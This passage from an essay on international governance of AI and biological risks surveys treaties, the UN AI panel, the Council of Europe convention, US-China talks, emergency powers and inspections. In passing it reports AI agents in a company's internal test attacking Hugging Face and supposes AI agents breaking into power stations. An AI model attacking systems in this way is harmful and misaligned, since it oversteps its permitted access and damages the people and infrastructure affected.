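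On balance, separate treaties seem better, with one small international body to watch for new dangers and for those that combine several technologies. This would fill the gap that Rhodes and Kemp identified without delaying a ban on mirror bacteria until there is an agreement about AI. The body could begin by studying the risks and later draft rules, the approach that Wilson and Baum thought most promising.

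### International efforts on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The panel summarises research but does not prescribe policy, and neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses. The panel might eventually do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did for the climate. Countries agreed a climate treaty four years after that panel was created. However, the United States voted against appointing the AI panel's members in 2026, and no treaty on advanced AI can do much without US participation.

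The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban some uses. But the convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security, and mostly leaves out systems still in development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's internal test, so the convention might not have applied to them.

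The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September 2026 that, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power stations and the government there took this for a deliberate attack. It does not limit what either country may build, but each government would need some such contact before it could agree on limits and check that the other was keeping them.

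In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that even without a new treaty, international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, although nobody knows the probability. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider already a general principle of international law.

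International law gives this argument some support. Human rights law already requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty, which many governments had denied, to prevent significant harm to the climate. But scientists strongly agree about climate change and agree much less about extinction by AI. Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution is a general principle of law or only a policy that some treaties adopt.

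Even if Druzin and his colleagues are right, governments would still have to work out which rules to make. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, so a case against China would have to rely on customary law. The argument may be most useful in domestic courts, where citizens could ask for an order making their government explain why it has done nothing.

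### Lerner's case for nation-states

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the American law professor Lerner argues that global threats do not need global institutions. He says that countries will not agree, because they expect different gains and losses from the same technology, and that even if they did, a single institution would encourage everyone to make the same mistakes. He prefers separate national efforts, and points out that American agencies built the atomic bomb, reached the Moon and found most of the dangerous asteroids without a world authority.

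His argument for redundancy shows where he is right and where he is not. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = about 65 per cent

This is a good reason to let many countries look for vaccines or ways to control AI, where one success is enough. But if ten countries each run an independent project with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same formula gives a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Each additional project raises that chance, so a treaty could restrict the most dangerous experiments and leave countries free to compete on everything else.

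Lerner also argues that dangerous AI research is cheap and easy to hide, so nobody could enforce a ban. That has become less true of the most advanced models, which companies train in data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. It may become true again as cheaper models catch up. Elsewhere he recommends voluntary guidelines like those from Asilomar, although he doubts that scientists will obey such rules when fame and money are at stake.

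His objection about accountability is harder to answer. Voters can remove a government that bans a useful medicine, but they could not remove the experts in Wilson's treaty. Only a majority of member states could overrule them. It would be safer if the experts published findings and recommendations and elected governments decided on bans.

### Emergency powers

A treaty that depends entirely on consent may fail in an emergency if one country refuses to contain a danger to all the others. In The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, Manfred Kohler proposes letting a panel declare an existential risk "urgent" by a qualified majority. Member states would then have to act against it within their borders and ask for help if they could not. If a member refused, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it. Kohler would also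 add a clause to trade deals and other agreements so that countries could suspend their obligations to a state that failed to act.

The threat of losing trade might work where an appeal to conscience would not. But a powerful country could use the same procedure against a rival by calling the rival's research an existential risk. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly on the claim that it had biological weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. Sanctions would also work unevenly, since a small country could hardly punish the United States or China.

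The treaty could reduce the danger of abuse by having one body establish the facts and another decide on the response, ending every emergency measure unless members renew it, and giving the accused state a hearing in court. It could also rule out military force. None of this would fully protect a weak country, but an open procedure is probably safer than letting powerful states act on their own suspicions. The greatest danger would come from a permanent global authority with its own police and surveillance, which none of the laboratory safeguards requires. People might be unable to remove such an authority if it became oppressive.

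### Catching cheats

Inspections are difficult in biology because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant facilities are making weapons, and an inspection detects 90 per cent of weapons work but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. Inspectors would flag 9 weapons facilities and about 500 innocent ones. AI could help choose which sites to inspect by comparing satellite images, purchases and publications, but it could not easily determine what a scientist intended to do with a microbe.

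An imperfect inspection system may still deter cheating, because a government that wants a secret weapon has to hide it from its own staff as well as from inspectors. Inspectors could also follow up a suspicious result with interviews and samples. Laboratory safety is easier to inspect, since an inspector can check whether a door seals or a filter works without judging anyone's intentions.

Compliance with international rules on AI would be hard to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, and governments can keep track of advanced chips, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. Inspectors would need access to the computers themselves, which companies and armies would resist because it could expose their secrets.

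### What poorer countries would gain

Poorer countries would suffer from a global catastrophe at least as much as rich ones, but they have had less say in the rules. Wilson and Baum considered negotiating a treaty through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and noted that it then had 34 members, compared with 193 in the United Nations. A deal between the United States and China would leave out every other country. Wilson's proposal to limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what regulators can oversee could also be unfair, because it could stop a country that has no high-security laboratory from ever building one.

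This unfairness can also make everyone less safe. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The same disagreement is now holding up the Pandemic Agreement, which the organisation's members adopted in May 2025 but cannot sign until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the medicines that come from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then have no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. A July 2026 meeting ended without agreement. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), the deadline for the annex was moving to May 2027.

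The Montreal Protocol is a better model. Its members gave poorer countries about ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals and created a fund to help them pay for substitutes. A biological treaty could similarly pay for safer laboratories and disease monitoring in countries that accept inspections, and promise them a share of vaccines in a pandemic. Richer countries would benefit too, because they would hear of outbreaks sooner.
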